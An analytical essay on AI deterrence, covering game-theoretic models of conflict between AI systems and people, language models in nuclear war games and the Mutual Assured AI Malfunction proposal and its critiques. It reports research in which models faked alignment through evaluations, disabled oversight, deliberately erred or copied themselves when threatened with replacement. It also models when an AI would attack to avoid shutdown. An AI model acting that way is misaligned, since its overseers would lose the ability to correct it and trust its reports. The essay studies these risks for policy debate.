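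An attack by an AI might be hard to trace. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that an AI could imitate another country's coding style or attack through a swarm of programs with no clear operator. That would lower *a*, the chance of identifying the attacker, and could start the kind of catalytic war that Schelling found mainly in novels.

The speed of AI is another difficulty. Officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they had time to check the sensors. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that an AI might work 100 times as fast as a person. At that rate, it could do 5 to 12 hours of human thinking in the three to seven minutes a president would have to answer a missile attack.

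People can talk to an AI system without a hotline or a translator, but they have no good way to verify its promises. The AI company Anthropic trained a misaligned version of its model Claude, meaning one with goals its developers did not want, to see whether it would hide them. According to Salib and Goldstein, the model decided to pretend to be aligned until it had passed every evaluation. Test results may therefore fail to reveal what a system intends or can do, and there is no equivalent of the satellites that let each Cold War superpower count the other's missile silos.

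A threat to switch off an AI system is easy to believe while only the system's owner would suffer. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how economies and armies could come to depend on AI so heavily that a shutdown would wreck them. The threat would then be hard to believe for the same reason as the American promise to defend Europe with nuclear weapons, because carrying it out would do enormous harm to the side that made it.

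### Why an AI with nothing to lose might strike first

A company can legally delete or retrain any AI system it owns. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company does better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent, even if the old system has done nothing wrong, so f in the inequality is high.

Suppose a system expects a 95 percent chance of shutdown if it attacks and a 90 percent chance if it doesn't. With a D of 1,000, the expected penalty for attacking is 50. Making shutdown certain after an attack would raise the penalty to 100. Cutting the chance of shutdown without an attack from 90 to 20 percent instead would raise it to 750.

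Salib and Goldstein reach the same conclusion with a game-theoretic model. In it, people can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI can attack by permanently disempowering people.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

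Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. Fines and criminal penalties would not help, because the AI already expects the worst. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on attack being highly profitable. If a one-sided attack yielded 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

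They consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted, so that an AI would lose less by obeying. In their example, people get 5,000 from exploiting an obedient AI, and the right moves 1,500 of that to the AI. The AI then prefers obeying (1,500) to fighting (1,000), and people still prefer exploiting it (3,500) to leaving it alone (3,000). But if exploiting an obedient AI were worth only 3,999, no transfer could satisfy both sides, since the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. The AI would also have to trust people to keep honouring a right that costs them money.

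Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might, for example, invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, but they could not enforce an agreement not to fight, because the winner could destroy the court. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth slightly more than the 5,000 gained from a successful attack.

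This result is more delicate than they suggest. They say more trades would generally make up for discounting future gains, but if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. Mutual attack also remains stable in their final table, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Trading is the better choice only if the other side's chance of attacking is below 50 percent when lasting trade is worth 6,000, or below about 9 percent when it is worth 5,100. Schelling's homeowner and burglar have the same problem, and contracts would solve it only if each side already had some confidence in the other.

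Hendrycks and colleagues oppose giving AI systems rights for the foreseeable future. Because an AI can be copied in seconds while a person takes decades to mature, AI systems that owned property might soon outnumber people. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead tie every AI agent to a legal entity with people behind it. That would make someone answerable for the agent's conduct, but the agent would still have the same reason to fear replacement.

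### Language models in nuclear war games

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer test. (He is not the Keith Payne who criticised American theories of stability.)

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which it did not have to follow. The simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and told only the side that had made the move that this was an accident.

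At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves, and after 18 percent of those that reached tactical use. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2 to that level.

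GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly by holding back while they escalated. In its eight games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons much more readily and won six. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. That is plausible, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

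His claim that mutual credibility can speed up escalation has weaker support. Two copies of Claude found each other's threats highly credible, and their game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

A more basic limitation is that the models had nothing at stake. They played fictional leaders in games that always produced a winner, and some of their instructions said the opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games, so the 95 percent can't be compared with a human figure. The results are more relevant to AI as an adviser to governments than to how a system would respond to a threat against itself.

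Other experiments come closer to that. In two studies that Salib and Goldstein cite, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable their oversight or tried to copy themselves to another server. The researchers designed these situations to test whether such behaviour could occur, so the results do not show how common it would be in ordinary use.

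The threat in those studies was partly to the models' goals. A system that accepted its own shutdown would still have something to lose if it cared about its successors' goals. Developers could threaten to retrain it, and it would have a reason to resist.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments racing to build AI have the same kinds of things to lose as governments did in the Cold War. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, and colleagues including Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, argued that these governments could deter one another through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

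They expect that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could let one country dominate the rest, perhaps by finding hidden submarines or making missile defence work. If the country lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not the country kept control, and a government that expected this would have less reason to begin.

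The paper sets out a ladder of responses:

1. Spying on developers.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power plants.
4. Missile strikes or other physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

The abstract describes the sabotage as "preventive", but the conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) clarify in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM means pre-emption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most of the ladder is therefore deterrence by denial, which lowers G, the expected gain from racing, and only the top step threatens much additional punishment.

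Denial has to be very reliable to deter an AI project. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, objected that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by suffering sabotage. If a project costs 100 and would bring a gain of 1,000, it is worth trying unless sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to stop it. If the rival also inflicts a punishment of 400 whenever it stops the project, the threshold falls to about 64 percent, but the punishment increases the risk of war.

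The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage would do more than delay an AI project. Its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises the essay reports, American and Chinese sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

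Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A government that has to protect its project has less to spend on research, and it may choose safer methods if rivals reserve their strongest threats for the riskiest methods.

### Seven features of MAD

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction work and argue that MAIM does not have them in the same way. The last column gives answers from *Superintelligence Strategy* and from Hendrycks and Khoja.

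| Feature of MAD | Objection to MAIM | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI progress is gradual, with nothing like a missile launch | Fully automated AI research is a line, and vaguer lines can deter too |
| A visible attack | Developers might hide or disperse a project, and rivals might misjudge it | Datacentres are large, and spying can lead on to inspections |
| Clear attribution | An AI attack could look like another country's | Sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it |
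| Forces that survive a first strike | Nobody knows what an AI-enabled attack could destroy | Rivals act before the AI is ready |
| Retaliation that succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild | Weak security and fragile chip supplies leave projects exposed |
| Weapons that stay under control | An AI might escape | This gives even allies a reason to object |
| Mutual understanding | Few governments think in these terms | Norms will change as officials grasp the stakes |

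The answers on attribution and surviving forces are reasonable, since a state that acts first does not need to identify an attacker or survive an attack. But the answer on attribution conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's plan to use mild sabotage to communicate rising discomfort, so that a rival can back down before anything worse happens. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise many cyberattacks, and a government that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary bug will not know it is being warned.

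The threat of retaliation may deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to nuclear retaliation. The United States could also reject Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), harden its datacentres and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them.

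### Where to draw the red line

MIRI's checklist for successful deterrence also has seven conditions. Three concern the red line: nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it, rivals can monitor it, and they can state it clearly. The threatening state must also be able and willing to act, the penalty it threatens must outweigh what the target would gain, and the target must respond to penalties.

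Hendrycks's clearest proposed line is an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and design their own successors. In his paper's example, 10,000 copies of a top AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace, do the work of a million researchers. Even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

MIRI objects that a country could approach this line by salami tactics, with each new model speeding up research a little more and no single step clearly justifying an attack. A rival that waits for full autonomy may be too late, and one that acts earlier would be attacking what most people regard as ordinary business. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names two other critical capabilities, sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. AI may have reached the virology threshold before the paper appeared, since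 Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems without safeguards were already beating experts on many virology benchmarks.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They add that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But automated research would be harder to notice than a grid failure, because it looks much like earlier research, only faster.

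MIRI would set the line earlier, at things that are easier to observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. This would leave a much wider margin for error. It would also delay useful kinds of AI, and governments would have to accept that delay before the danger was obvious.

### Watching a rival's progress

Satellites can find a large datacentre but cannot see how capable its models are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons why rivals would misjudge each other:

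- Chips, computing power and datacentres are incomplete measures, because better algorithms can produce sudden gains. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American rivals.
- A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can report it.
- At least a dozen laboratories in the United States develop advanced models, some of them at several sites.
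- Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to copy it, and may provoke the rival it was meant to reassure.

A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a bid to build superintelligence. It might also miss a real bid. Arnold thinks the fear of missing one could push each side to attack early, especially if each knew the other was thinking the same way.

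Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening unrelated assets, but that would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied. This would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman found between a state's openness to inspection and its security. Arnold objected that such tools did not yet exist and might arrive too late.

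More rivals would make a mistaken attack more likely, because under MAIM any rival that sees an unacceptable risk may attack. If each of five rivals had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a harmless project was dangerous, the chance that at least one did so would be about 41 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They attribute this danger to the race itself and think MAIM would reduce it by giving states milder ways to respond.

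### Keeping projects exposed

MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the ABM Treaty and want states to agree not to fortify their datacentres. They also want large datacentres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They think fortification is impractical in any case. Burying the largest datacentres could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

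The comparison between MAIM and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty overlooks how each country protected its weapons. The treaty left cities exposed but allowed each country to defend some of its missiles, and both countries kept others in silos and submarines. Because these forces were secure, each government had a reason to wait during a crisis. MAIM would leave exposed the datacentres that each side fears losing, which makes them more like the unprotected bombers and missiles of the 1950s than the arsenals of 1972. A government that expected an attack on its datacentres might strike its rival's first.

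Destroying a datacentre does not kill a country's population or eliminate its nuclear weapons, so a mistaken strike would be less disastrous than a mistaken nuclear attack if both governments could keep the conflict from spreading. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would need to last only for some years, until states could replace it with a system they could verify.
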